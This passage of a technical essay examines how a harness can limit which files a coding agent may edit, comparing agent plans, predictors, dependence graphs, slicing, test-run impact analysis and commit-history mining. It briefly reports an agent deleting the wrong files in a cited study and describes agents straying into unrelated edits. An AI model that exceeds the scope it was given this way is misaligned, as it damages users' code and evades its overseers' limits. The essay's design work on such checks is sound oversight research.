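Going from the strictest rule to the loosest adds about one file per issue and raises recall by less than nine points. The model mostly misses the same files each time. The method causes some of these misses, since Yang and colleagues remove test and documentation paths from the list that both answers agree on. Much longer lists still miss files. SweRank, a system trained to rank functions by their relevance to an issue, reached a recall of 0.717 with nearly twelve files per issue.

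These predictors are better at supplying a seed. In 77 percent of the issues, the file SweRank ranked first needed a change. Code analysis can start from that file and look for the others, which the issue's text may not hint at. In the remaining 23 percent, the analysis would start from the wrong file.

### A separate predictor or the agent's own plan

The editing agent can also make the prediction itself. Before it edits anything, the harness asks it to list the files it expects to change, and this declared plan becomes the permitted set. The plan takes little extra work, because the agent has to explore the repository anyway. It can also include files that the agent intends to create, and it fits the agent's chosen solution. For example, if the agent intends to fix the shop's rounding in cart.py and invoice.py, its plan would list both files. A predictor of the developers' solution would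 list money.py instead, and the limit would then flag two edits that the agent's solution needs.

*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how good such lists are. The researchers took merged pull requests from two open-source projects, DragonFly and React, and had a language model rewrite each one as a task at four levels of detail. An agent then listed the files it considered relevant. The table shows the F1 of the best of three Claude models.

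| Task text | DragonFly | React |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than the title | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Adds the affected component | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Adds the context, such as how the failure occurs | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Adds guidance on the kind of fix | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The wording of the task made more difference than the choice of model. On React, averaged over the three models, the list included every changed file for 14 percent of tasks with the shortest text, 42 percent with the contextual text and 60 percent with the guided text. With the shortest text, 60 percent of the lists contained no correct file. The guided-text figures are optimistic for ordinary use because that text contains hints from the finished pull request. Sun and colleagues compared the lists with the developers' changes, not with the agent's later edits, so the figures do not show how often an agent would depart from its own plan.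 Still, a one-line task is a poor basis for limiting which files an agent may edit, and asking the user for more detail may improve the prediction more than changing the predictor would.

A plan's main weakness is that an agent that misreads the task will also misstate its scope. If smolagents had declared a plan before it deleted the wrong files in the tests by Do and colleagues, the plan would presumably have named those same files, and the limit would have allowed the deletions. A plan can catch only an agent that departs from it, such as one that sets out to fix money.py and then starts tidying auth.py. An agent can also list far more files than it needs, so the harness should check how many files the plan lists.

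A separate predictor is useful as a second opinion if it makes different mistakes. Yang and colleagues' repeated answers suggest that another call to the same model will mostly repeat its errors, so a different model is the safer choice. The extra prediction need not use many tokens. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) used two small models as read-only predictors on SWE-bench Verified. The faster one, Qwen4B, took 15 to 18 seconds per issue and used at most about 2 percent as many tokens as the repair. But the two models predicted exactly the right set of files for only 48 to 54 percent of the issues, even though most issues in the benchmark need only one file.

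Al Awad and Ivanov gave these predictions to the editing agent as suggestions and left it free to edit other files. The share of issues it resolved rose from 44.7 percent to about 49 percent, and to 52.4 percent when the suggestions were the files the developers had edited. An imperfect list can therefore help an agent that is free to ignore it. The experiment does not show what would happen if the harness blocked every edit outside the list, in which case a wrong prediction could keep the agent from editing a file it needs to change.

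A harness could ask the agent for a plan and compare it with the separate prediction before any edit. If the plan contains a file that is not in the prediction, a person can check that file before the agent changes it. On tasks like those of Fattha and colleagues, however, even the best predictors miss at least one file about half the time, so many of these checks would find a mistake in the prediction, not in the plan.

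## Extending the prediction through code dependences and slices

Once a predictor has supplied a seed, static analysis, which reads code without running it, can search for the other files to edit. It builds a dependence graph and collects everything connected to the seed. A graph of files takes little computation to build but connects code that has little in common, while a graph of single statements is more exact but takes much more computation. Both graphs show what a change can affect, but most of that code needs no edit.

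### Imports and calls

The coarsest graph is the import graph, in which each file is a node and an edge runs from a file to every file it imports. The files that depend on a seed are the ones from which a chain of edges leads to it. If $f \to g$ means that file $f$ imports file $g$, and $\to^*$ stands for a chain of zero or more imports, the set for a seed $s$ is

$$D(s) = \{\, f : f \to^* s \,\}$$

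A short program can compute this set. It starts with a list that holds only the seed. It removes a file from the list, marks it, adds every unmarked file that imports it, and repeats until the list is empty. *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) uses the same procedure on a graph of statements. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

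In the shop example, the seed is money.py. The search first adds cart.py and invoice.py, which import it. It then adds api.py, which imports cart.py, and report.py and tests/test_invoice.py, which import invoice.py. Nothing imports these three, so the search ends with six files. The task needs two of them (money.py and the test), so precision is 2/6. It also needs docs/prices.md, which the search cannot reach, so recall is 2/3.

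Used as a limit, this set correctly flags a stray edit to auth.py. But it also wrongly flags the needed edit to docs/prices.md and fails to flag a needless edit to cart.py. The search did find the test, however, which word matching could easily have missed.

A call graph is finer because its nodes are functions, with an edge from each function to the functions it calls. Suppose report.py uses invoice.py only to look up customers' names. Then no chain of calls leads from report.py to the rounding function, so the call graph rules out report.py and precision rises to 2/5. But cart.py does call the rounding function, so no call graph will rule out cart.py.

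### Which direction to follow

The search above goes from a changed file to the files that use it, to find what the edit may affect. To find the cause of a wrong result, the search goes the other way, from the file that produced the result to the files it uses. *Practical fine-grained static slicing of optimized code* (Ernst, 1994) makes the same distinction between slices. A forward slice shows what depends on an expression's meaning, and a backward slice shows what that meaning depends on.

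An issue usually describes a wrong result. If a customer complains that an invoice is a cent too low, a predictor may well choose invoice.py as the seed, even though the fix belongs in money.py. A forward search from invoice.py will not reach money.py. The table compares several searches for the rounding task.

| Seed and search | Permitted files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| money.py, forward | money, cart, invoice, api, report, test | 2/6 | 2/3 |
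| invoice.py, forward | invoice, api, report, test | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| invoice.py, backward | invoice, money | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| invoice.py, one search each way | invoice, money, api, report, test | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| money.py, either way at every step | every file except the document | 2/7 | 2/3 |

Searching once in each direction compensates for a seed at the wrong end of the chain. Letting the search change direction at every step is much worse, because it reaches unrelated files. For example, it goes up from money.py to api.py, then down to auth.py, which has nothing to do with prices. In a larger repository, where some file imports almost everything, the search will soon permit edits to most of the code.

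### Dependence graphs and slices

A program dependence graph has a node for each statement and two main kinds of edge. A data edge connects a statement that sets a variable to one that uses the value, if some path between them leaves the variable unchanged. A control edge connects a condition or loop to the statements it can cause to run or be skipped. Here is a function from invoice.py, followed by the one it calls in money.py.

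```python
 1  def make_invoice(prices, rate, weight):
 2      net = 0
 3      count = 0
 4      for price in prices:
 5          net = net + price
 6          count = count + 1
 7      tax = to_cents(net * rate)
 8      postage = to_cents(weight * 0.4)
 9      return count, tax, postage

10  def to_cents(amount):
11      return round(amount, 2)
```

Suppose the tax on line 9 is wrong. Line 7 sets it, using rate from line 1 and net from lines 2 and 5. Line 5 runs only inside the loop on line 4, which also supplies the price. The call on line 7 depends on lines 10 and 11. The backward slice therefore consists of lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 11, and a programmer looking for the error can ignore the counting and the postage. A forward slice from line 3 contains lines 6 and 9, the only lines that the starting count affects.

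*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice relative to a slicing criterion, a pair $(i, V)$ of a statement and a set of variables. A slice is any program that can be made by deleting statements from the original without changing the values of the variables in $V$ at statement $i$, for every input on which the original halts. The whole program is always a slice of itself, so the difficulty is finding a small one.

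Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. If an assignment to x follows a computation that may run forever, the assignment belongs in the smallest slice for x only if the computation finishes, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Slicers therefore keep every statement their analysis cannot rule out, so even a slicer with no bugs will include some code that has no effect on the result.

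Calls between functions also make slices larger than necessary. Horwitz and colleagues join the graphs of all the functions into a system dependence graph, with edges for calls, for arguments going in and for results coming out. In the example, a plain backward search on this graph enters to_cents from line 7, works back to the parameter amount, and then leaves through every call of to_cents, including the one on line 8. The slice for the tax now includes the postage, along with whatever cart.py passes to to_cents. This is a mistake, because no run of the program enters a function from line 7 and returns to line 8. Weiser's method has the same fault.

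To prevent it, Horwitz and colleagues add a shortcut edge at each call, from every argument to every result that the argument can influence. They then search backward in two passes:

1. Starting from the criterion, the search moves through the current function and up into the functions that call it. It uses the shortcuts to get past calls, without entering the called functions.
2. Starting from everything marked so far, the search moves down into the called functions, and never back up to their callers.

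In the example, the shortcut on line 7 leads from the tax to net * rate. The first pass marks lines 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1 and continues into whatever code calls make_invoice. The second pass enters to_cents, marks lines 11 and 10, and stops. Neither pass marks line 8 or the calls in cart.py. This precaution matters most for a limit when many files share a small helper function, because a plain search will connect them all through it.

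The two passes do not help with the rounding task. A forward slice from line 11 contains lines 7, 8 and 9 and everything that uses their results, because the new rounding rule can affect all of that code.

### How much of a program a slice covers

Slices of real programs are large. Binkley, Gold and Harman (2007), in *An empirical study of static program slice size*, computed every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Ignoring the calling context, as a plain search does, made slices 50 percent larger, which brought them to about half the program. Slicing by whole functions instead of statements made slices 33 percent larger.

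A limit on files would probably permit an even larger share, because a single statement in the slice brings in its whole file. It would still flag some stray edits, but an agent could rewrite a lot of unrelated code without being flagged. The study also suggests where to spend effort when building a slicer. Calling context and the choice between functions and statements had about ten times as much influence on slice size as other refinements, such as working out more exactly what each pointer refers to.

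Ranking the statements in a slice is one way to shrink the permitted set. *Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* keeps the whole forward slice and scores each statement by how likely a change is to affect it. A limit could then permit edits only to the high-scoring statements. But a statement can be affected without needing an edit. The callers of to_cents would score highly because every price passes through it, yet they need no edit.

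Slices confined to one file are much smaller. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) sliced forward and backward from the lines changed by the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, staying within the same files. This increased the average from 14 lines to 20, while adding ten lines above and below each changed line increased it to 58. Limiting edits to a 20-line slice could catch needless rewriting inside the right file. But Sepidband and colleagues started from the lines the patches changed, and a tool that sets a limit would have to guess those lines.

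### How well call graphs predict effects

For a whole repository, a call graph is more practical. Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, measured how often call graphs miss real effects. They changed ten Java projects about 17,000 times, making one small change at a time, such as turning < into <=. After each change, they ran the tests and counted the failing ones as the true impact. The call graph's prediction was every test that called the changed method, directly or through other methods.

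The study used several versions of the graph. The basic one contains only direct calls. A fuller one adds the class hierarchy, so a call to a method also leads to subclasses' versions of that method. The fullest also connects methods that write a field to methods that read it. The table gives the results for altered comparisons, as an unweighted average across the ten projects.

| Call graph | Precision | Recall | Changes with every failing test predicted |
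|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 61% | 68% | 58% |
| With class hierarchy | 46% | 84% | 76% |
| With class hierarchy and fields | 38% | 87% | 80% |

Musco and colleagues favour the basic graph because it has the best F1 score more often than the other graphs. The last column matters more for limiting an agent's edits because it measures inclusiveness. By that measure, the class hierarchy is well worth adding, while fields help only a little.

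The results behind these averages varied widely between projects. In Commons Lang, direct calls alone predicted every failing test for 90 percent of the altered comparisons. In Gson, a library that relies heavily on subclasses, adding the class hierarchy raised this share from 36 to 93 percent but cut precision from 43 to 17 percent. In Commons Collections, even the fullest graph reached only 39 percent. The results depended more on the project than on the kind of change, so a builder should test a graph on the repository where it will be used.

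These figures count failing tests rather than edits, so they measure only how completely a call graph captures the effects of a change. That completeness sets an upper limit on how well the call graph can identify which of those effects require edits.

Call graphs are also fast. Musco and colleagues' own graphs took at most 11 seconds to build, so a harness could build a new one for every run, and each prediction took less than 45 milliseconds. JavaPDG, which builds a statement-level graph first, took 16 minutes for the smallest project and more than 40 hours for the largest. Newer tools and computers are presumably faster, but a gap this wide is a good reason to start with call graphs.

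### Links that static analysis gets wrong

Musco and colleagues trace poor recall to missing edges and poor precision to superfluous ones.

Dynamic dispatch can make the analyser add false dependences or miss real ones. When a program runs item.price(), the class of the item determines which version of price runs, and the analyser may not know the class. If it adds an edge to every version, it links the call to versions that the call never runs. If it picks one version, it may miss the right one. Java programs declare types, which narrows the choice. Python programs often don't, so the analyser has to infer the type or match methods by name.

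With reflection, a program looks up a function by name while it runs. Musco and colleagues give the example of a method called op that finds and calls the multiplication method this way. A fault in multiplication makes the test of op fail, but the graph has no path between the multiplication method and the test. They suggest searching the source for uses of reflection and warning the user. A limit could attach the same warning to its flags, so a person knows a link may be missing.

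Dynamic imports hide whole files from the import graph. If the shop's api.py read a list of payment methods from a settings file and imported a module for each, the graph would contain none of those edges. A graph of the code also leaves out configuration files. If money.py read the number of decimal places from a settings file, changing that number would alter every price, but the graph would have no node for it.

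When a program generates a source file from a template, the agent should edit the template, because the next build will overwrite any changes to the generated file. However, the analyser finds the generated file through the code that imports it, so the limit would permit edits there and flag the correct edit to the template.

Analysers also miss calls across languages. A web page written in JavaScript may call api.py through a web address, which an analyser treats as ordinary text. *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that conventional slicers each depend on a parser and rules for one language, so they struggle in repositories that mix several.

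A builder can repair some of these gaps by hand. Maintainers usually know which template produces which file, where the plug-ins are, and which documents describe which modules. A short list of extra edges, such as one from docs/prices.md to money.py, would raise recall in the shop from 2/3 to 3/3. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, though, because an outdated entry causes the same errors as a faulty analyser.

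### Limiting how far the search goes

Stopping the search after a fixed number of edges, or hops, can keep the permitted set small, but it can also select the wrong files. In the shop, one hop from money.py gives money.py, cart.py and invoice.py. This is worse than not searching, because it permits two files that need no edit and still misses the test, which is two hops away. A second hop reaches the test but also adds api.py and report.py.

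One hop would be enough for a task such as renaming to_cents, which would require edits in every file that calls it by name but not in files further away. Changing a function's name or parameters usually requires edits one hop away. Changing its body usually requires none in the calling code, unless a caller relied on the old behaviour. Tests are an exception because they often contain expected results. A sensible rule for a change like the rounding fix would therefore follow the graph to any distance but keep only the seed and the tests. In the shop, this gives money.py and tests/test_invoice.py, with a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3. The rule misses any other file that needs an edit.

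On real tasks, even one hop can add many unneeded files. Sepidband and colleagues took the files in each SWE-bench Verified reference patch and added every file that imports them or that they import. The patches change 1.25 files on average, but the expanded sets averaged 18.12 files, and the largest had 579. If these sets were used to limit edits, their precision would be about 7 percent over all tasks. The hop found no needed files because the starting set already held all of them. With a single seed file, it would sometimes find another, though most of these tasks change only one file.

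However, the extra files were useful to read. In 14 of 20 set-ups, GPT-5-mini repaired more bugs with them than with the patch's files alone. An agent that fixes money.py may need to see how cart.py uses it. A limit based on dependences should therefore restrict writing but not reading.

An alternative to capping distance is to cap the number of neighbours inspected. Wang, Petrenko and Rajlich (2019), in *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis*, tested such caps on 36 past change requests from three Java projects. Developers had modified between two and seven classes for each request. The study scored the caps against those modified classes, so the results apply directly to an edit limit. Each simulation started from one modified class and followed edges in both directions. A simulated programmer inspected a fixed number of the class's neighbours, then repeated the process from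 each relevant one. The table shows the share of the other modified classes that the programmer found, and the share of inspected classes that developers had modified.

| Neighbours inspected per class, as a share of all classes | Random choice: recall | Random choice: precision | Most calls first: recall | Most calls first: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (2–3 classes) | 78% | 12% | 50% | 23% |
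| 1% (3–6) | 91% | 11% | 87% | 15% |
| 2% (6–11) | 99% | 8% | 97% | 10% |
| 5% (15–28) | 99% | 5% | 99% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues also ranked neighbours by textual similarity to the current class, by textual similarity to the change request, and by past changes. They found no convincing improvement over inspecting neighbours at random. Ranking raised precision under the tightest cap but greatly reduced recall. A possible reason is that ranking keeps selecting the same few classes, while random choices spread across the program.

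The simulation's 8 percent precision, at 99 percent recall, is optimistic for an automatic limit. In the simulation, an algorithm with access to the true answer chose which classes the programmer continued from. A tool setting a limit would not have that answer, so to reach the same recall it would have to continue from every neighbour and permit many more classes.

Finer analysis does not necessarily find more of the needed edits. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which slicing had a class-level recall of only 11.65 percent, although other researchers had expected it to be high. In JHotDraw, one of their own three projects, a request to distinguish large icons from small ones changed seven classes. One of these was connected to the rest only through a shared utility class, which had so many neighbours that every ranking placed the needed class below the cap. Such widely used modules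 cause more trouble as repositories grow.

### Slices written by language models

A language model can read code in many languages and predict links that an analyser cannot prove, so researchers have tried using models to write slices directly. SliceMate, built by Chang and colleagues, divides the work among three GPT-4o agents. One writes a candidate slice, looking up functions as it finds calls to them. Another checks the slice for irrelevant and missing statements, and a third repairs it. The checks and repairs repeat for up to five rounds.

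Chang and colleagues tested SliceMate on slices that people had marked by hand. For 200 of these, the code came from real Java and Python projects and averaged 2,106 statements, and the slicing criterion was the assertion in a failing test. The table compares SliceMate with conventional slicers on these programs.

| Slicer | Python: precision | Python: recall | Java: precision | Java: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
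| Joern | 20% | 19% | 30% | 23% |
| JavaSlicer | – | – | 64% | 37% |
| TypeSlicer | – | – | 73% | 40% |
| SliceMate | 93% | 69% | 90% | 68% |

The low recall of the conventional tools is surprising, because slicers are supposed to keep everything that might matter. Part of the gap may arise because the hand-made slices include things like import statements, which tools tend to leave out. But Chang and colleagues found that the tools' slices covered an average of four functions while the true ones covered six, so the tools were missing real links between functions.

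SliceMate still misses almost a third of the statements, and its slice matched the true one exactly in only 2 percent of the Python programs and 6 percent of the Java ones. When a slice is used to limit edits, containing the code to be fixed matters more than an exact match. SliceMate's slices contained every faulty statement for 71 percent of the Python bugs and 84 percent of the Java bugs. They would have flagged a needed edit in the other 29 and 16 percent, and more often when a fix also touched documents or other code. Chang and colleagues also made the agents' job easier by supplying the relevant code files and a failing test, while many tasks begin with neither. A slice costs about 15 cents, so price is no obstacle. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably miss less.

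*SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy with a small model trained for slicing. Its constrained decoding lets the model choose only names and symbols that occur in the original program. After each statement, the decoder compares the structure of the slice with that of the program and drops the candidate if the two have become less similar. The model's slices matched the expected ones exactly for 92 percent of Java programs and 83 percent of Python programs, compared with 14 and 13 percent for GPT-5 prompted to reason step by step.

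These programs averaged about 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python, and the model accepts at most 512 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about repositories. He and colleagues also took their expected slices from conventional slicing tools, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce those tools' mistakes. Constrained decoding keeps the model from adding invented statements to a slice, but these hardly matter when the slice is used to limit edits, because they match nothing in the repository and so permit no edits. The harmful error is leaving out a statement that needs an edit, which constrained decoding does not prevent.

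Neither system is reliable enough to decide which statements an agent may edit. Either might do better at choosing files, though neither study measured this. One correct statement is enough to bring in its file, so a slice that misses a third of the statements could still include most of the files.

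## Extending the prediction with test runs and change history

Static analysis includes links that no run ever follows and misses links that exist only while a program runs. Test runs and version history can correct some of these errors. A test run shows which functions execute, and the version history shows which files developers have changed together. Like a dependence search, both methods start from a seed and look for other code that the change may affect.

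### Following one test run

Dynamic impact analysis runs the program, usually on its tests, and records the order in which functions start and finish. Any function that was still running when the seed ran, or that started later, might have used a value the seed produced, so the analysis adds it to the impact set.

Suppose the shop has one test, test_total, and the seed is the rounding function, to_cents. The test first calls check_credit, a function in invoice.py that decides whether a customer may pay later. It then calls make_invoice, which calls to_cents once for the tax and once for the postage. After comparing the tax with the expected amount, the test calls write_log, a helper in the test file that notes the time. The run consists of these events:

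| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | test_total starts |
| 1 | check_credit starts |
| 2 | control returns to test_total |
| 3 | make_invoice starts |
| 4 | to_cents starts, for the tax |
| 5 | control returns to make_invoice |
| 6 | to_cents starts, for the postage |
| 7 | control returns to make_invoice |
| 8 | control returns to test_total |
| 9 | write_log starts |
| 10 | control returns to test_total |

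A technique called PathImpact finds when the seed first starts, at event 4, and collects every function that starts or regains control from then on. This gives to_cents, make_invoice, test_total and write_log. PathImpact correctly leaves out check_credit, which finished before any rounding, but wrongly includes write_log, which runs later without using a price.

CoverageImpact stores much less. For each run, it stores one bit per function, set to 1 if the function ran. It takes all the functions from the runs that included the seed and keeps those that are also in a static forward slice from the seed. The slice excludes write_log. But if api.py passes invoice totals to check_credit elsewhere in the program, the slice contains check_credit, and CoverageImpact keeps it because the bits do not record that check_credit ran before the rounding.

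Execute-after sequences give the same answer as PathImpact without storing the whole trace. They keep two numbers for each function $f$: the event at which it first started, $\text{first}(f)$, and the last event at which it started or regained control, $\text{last}(f)$. The impact set of a seed $s$ is

$$I(s) = \{\, f : \text{last}(f) \geq \text{first}(s) \,\}$$

Here $\text{first}(s)$ is 4, so check_credit is the only function that drops out.

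| Function | First | Last | PathImpact and execute-after sequences | CoverageImpact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test_total | 0 | 10 | included | included |
| check_credit | 1 | 1 | – | included |
| make_invoice | 3 | 7 | included | included |
| to_cents | 4 | 6 | included | included |
| write_log | 9 | 9 | included | – |

At the file level, both columns contain money.py, invoice.py and tests/test_invoice.py. As a permitted set, these files have a precision of 2/3, compared with 2/6 for the import search, and the same recall of 2/3. Precision is higher because the test never runs the cart, the reports or the web interface. If the task had required an edit to cart.py, the limit would have flagged that edit.

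Orso, Apiwattanapong and colleagues, in *An Empirical Comparison of Dynamic Impact Analysis Algorithms*, ran PathImpact and CoverageImpact on successive versions of three Java programs. With whole test suites, PathImpact's impact sets were smaller by an average of only 3.8 percent of the program's methods. The largest program's test suite took under a minute to run, with or without recording coverage bits, but 15 to 17 hours with PathImpact. The PathImpact prototype was not built for speed, but its running time grows with the length of the trace, so a harness should record coverage bits or execute-after sequences instead.

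### Dynamic slices

A dynamic slice applies the same idea to single statements. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records a failing test as a sequence of events, each one execution of a statement. Data and control dependences work as in a static slice, but they connect events from this run. The backward slice contains every statement with at least one event that leads to the failing line through these dependences.

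In the shop's run, a backward slice from the comparison of the tax includes the rounding at event 4 but not the rounding of the postage at event 6. A forward slice from to_cents follows the same dependences in the opposite direction. It leaves out check_credit, which ran too early, and write_log, which used none of the results. It therefore avoids both errors in the table, but it requires a much more detailed recording of the run.

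Even an exact dynamic slice contains code that needs no edit. Wu and colleagues describe a bug in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, where a search function looked past the end of a text because it used the buffer's capacity instead of the text's length. The failing test had deleted some characters first, so the slice includes the statement that shortened the text, although that statement is correct and the developers changed only the search function. If the slice were the edit limit, a model could rewrite the deletion code without being flagged. Wu and colleagues use slices to choose what a language model reads, and slices are well suited to that purpose. With slices as context, DeepSeek-V3 repaired 313 bugs in the Defects4J collection, 77 more than the next-best tool did with the same model.

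### How accurate dynamic analysis is

A recording contains only paths that the program actually took, and it captures the dynamic calls and lookups by name that static analysis gets wrong. Dynamic impact sets are also smaller than static ones. These are reasons to expect dynamic sets to be precise, but earlier studies compared only the sizes of the sets and did not check their precision.

Cai and Santelices (2015), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis*, compared the predictions with what the changes did. They worked in four steps:

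1. They took two versions of a Java program that differed by one change.
2. They ran the tests on the older version and used execute-after sequences to predict which methods the change would affect.
3. They ran the same tests on both versions and recorded every statement executed and every value computed.
4. They counted a method as truly affected if any of its statements ran a different number of times or computed a different value.

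Most of the changes were artificial. The researchers altered a value or a branch at random, then treated the altered program as the older version and the original as the fixed version. They also used real commits and a set of faults that other researchers had prepared for experiments.

| Kind of change | Changes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in one method (eight programs) | 7,560 | 48% | 55% |
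| Developers' commits (three Apache projects) | 113 | 38% | 50% |
| Fixes of prepared faults (four programs) | 28 | 47% | 87% |

On real commits, more than 60 percent of the methods predicted to be affected were not, and the prediction missed half of the methods that were. Dynamic results are therefore less precise than believed, at least for analysis techniques that rely on the order of execution.

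Precision is low because a method can run after the changed code without depending on the change. In a small scheduling program with 24 methods, one change altered a single variable. Eighteen methods ran afterwards, but only eight of them used the variable, directly or indirectly.

The low recall is more surprising, because the tests were the same before and after the change. Recall can be low because a change can make the program take a different path. Suppose the shop adds a gift to every order of 100.00 or more, and the old rounding brings a test order to 99.99. The function that adds the gift doesn't run, so the recording doesn't contain it. After the fix, the function does run, so the fix has affected a function that isn't in the recording.

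This problem is worst for bugs that stop a program early. In 23 percent of the random changes, the faulty version produced at most half as many events as the fixed one. On these changes, precision rose to 78 percent, but recall fell to 38 percent. Agents often get this kind of task, since many bug reports describe a crash. A harness might recover some of the missing functions by also recording tests that pass through the seed without crashing.

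Test coverage is another limit. Of the 330 commits Cai and Santelices examined, only 116 changed executable code that the tests ran. The rest changed comments, declarations or untested methods, so there was nothing to trace.

All of these figures are for affected methods, and precision would probably be even lower if measured against the edits needed. The recording is quite good at identifying the tests that run the seed, which is useful because letting the agent edit only those tests' files is safer than letting it edit every test.

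### Mining past commits

Co-change mining ignores what the code does and looks only at which files developers changed in the same commit. It expresses the patterns as association rules. A rule $A \Rightarrow B$ means that commits which changed the files in $A$ tended to change those in $B$ as well. Two numbers describe its strength:

$$\text{support}(A \Rightarrow B) = n(A \cup B) \qquad\qquad \text{confidence}(A \Rightarrow B) = \frac{n(A \cup B)}{n(A)}$$

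Here $n(X)$ is the number of past commits that changed every file in $X$. Suppose the shop has a history of five commits:

| Commit | Files changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | money.py, tests/test_invoice.py, docs/prices.md |
| 2 | money.py, docs/prices.md |
| 3 | money.py, cart.py |
| 4 | invoice.py, tests/test_invoice.py |
| 5 | money.py, tests/test_invoice.py, docs/prices.md |

Four commits changed money.py. Three of them also changed docs/prices.md, so the rule from money.py to the document has support 3 and confidence 3/4. The rule to the test has support 2 and confidence 2/4, and the rule to cart.py has support 1 and confidence 1/4. If the limit requires support of at least 2 and confidence of at least 1/2, it permits money.py, the test and the document, which is exactly the needed set.

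An invented history can easily give perfect results, but real histories also link code to related documents. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* describes ROSE, a tool that Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues built to recommend further changes based on past ones. The paper gives several examples of links that no dependence search would have found. In the Eclipse programming environment, developers changed a list of settings 11 times, and in 10 of those commits they also changed a plain-text properties file. In Python's own library, a function written in C and one written in Python changed together in 10 of 11 cases. In the PostgreSQL database, the manual pages for creating and deleting users always changed together with those for creating and deleting databases, because they share options and examples.

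ROSE requires a past commit that contains everything the programmer has changed so far, which is a serious restriction when there are several seeds. If a predictor returns both money.py and invoice.py, ROSE can't recommend anything, because no commit in the shop's history contains both. *Generalizing the Analysis of Evolutionary Coupling for Software Change Impact Analysis* (Rolfsnes, Di Alesio and colleagues, 2016) introduced TARMAQ, an algorithm that relaxes this requirement. *Practical Guidelines for Change Recommendation using Association Rule Mining* (Moonen, Di Alesio and colleagues, 2016) explains that TARMAQ uses the commits that overlap most with the set of changed files. Every commit in the shop's history contains one of the two seeds, so TARMAQ uses all five and can recommend the test and the document. If the seeds were money.py and docs/prices.md, it would use only commits 1,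 2 and 5, which contain both.

Large commits can make unrelated files look related. If someone updates the copyright line in all eight files, the history shows auth.py and money.py changing together. ROSE ignores commits that change more than 30 items, and most later tools have a similar cut-off. Moonen and colleagues warn that a very low cut-off also discards real evidence. Very small commits are a problem too, since a commit that changes one file gives no evidence of co-change. The median commit changed a single file in all ten large systems that Moonen and colleagues studied.

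### How much history finds

Zimmermann and colleagues tested ROSE on eight open-source projects. They gave ROSE one changed item from each commit, such as a function or a section of a document, and had it predict the others from earlier commits, using at most ten recommendations. ROSE recommended something in 66 percent of cases. In those cases its precision was 29 percent and its recall 33 percent, and one of its first three recommendations was correct 70 percent of the time. A limit based only on these predictions would cause false alarms on most changes that span several places, but combining them with other sources adds only a handful of extra permissions per task.

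ROSE can also check for omissions. With strict thresholds (a support of 3 and a confidence of 0.9), it gave a false warning on only 2 percent of complete commits. But when the researchers left one item out of a commit, it gave a warning only 3 percent of the time. Such rules would seldom produce a warning, but when they did, a harness could ask the agent whether it has forgotten the document.

Change history contains nothing about a file that does not exist yet. Zimmermann and colleagues partly address this by also recording when a developer adds something to a given file or directory. A rule can then permit a new file in tests/ without naming it, which fits the directory-based rule that new files need anyway. This raised recall from 19 to 25 percent on commits with additions or deletions, compared with 44 percent on commits that only altered existing items. The method therefore works better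 for bug fixes than for new features.

Past commits can help even without a seed. Falessi and colleagues link each class to the ten most recent requirements that changed it, then compare the text of a new requirement with the text of those ten. A file can then match a task because similar tasks changed it before, even if its code shares no words with the task description. Adding this information improved the accuracy of their predictions by more than 60 percent on average across four Java projects. The method depends on developers citing the issue number in their commit messages, and the researchers chose projects where most did.

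### History and test runs compared

*Caprese* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) tested evidence from test runs and from change history on the same changes. The tool handles Node.js applications, which run JavaScript outside the browser. JavaScript is hard to analyse statically because programs often pass functions around and run them later in response to events. Caprese runs the tests and builds a dependence graph from the calls, events, timers and shared data it observes. It then ranks functions by their distance from the changed ones, instead of taking everything that ran later. Separately, it searches the commit history for functions that changed together. A hybrid mode first lists the functions that both methods found, then alternates between the remaining functions on the two lists.

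The researchers chose ten past changes at random from each of ten applications. Two people worked out by hand which functions each change could affect. The table gives the precision of the first 5, 20 and 60 recommendations, averaged over the ten applications.

| Source | First 5 | First 20 | First 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 65% | 47% | 29% |
| History | 51% | 43% | 42% |
| Hybrid | 57% | 46% | 34% |
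| TARMAQ | 33% | 25% | 22% |

Test runs did best on short lists, and change history did best on long ones. Functions one step from the change are often affected, but the share affected falls quickly with distance. The precision of change history hardly drops as the limit on list length rises from 20 to 60, possibly because the method often runs out of candidates before reaching the limit. If so, part of its lead comes from returning shorter lists.

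The hybrid mode never had the best average, but test runs and change history often found different functions. Of the affected functions among the hybrid mode's first 60 recommendations, 43 percent came only from test runs, 35 percent only from history and 23 percent from both. History found duplicated code, functions connected through outside resources, and code that no test ran. The share of correct recommendations that came only from history was 64 percent in one application and 9 percent in another.

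Tavakoli and Alimadadi studied only a hundred changes in ten fairly small applications and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also let the miner use commits made after the change it was predicting. A real tool could not do this, and it probably makes history look like a better predictor than it is. The choice of ground truth matters more for a limit on edits. The hand-made lists contain functions that a change may affect, whereas commits record functions that people edited, so history might compare better if the target were needed edits. The study also does not report recall, so it cannot show how often a limit built from the predicted lists would cause a false alarm.

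### Choosing a source

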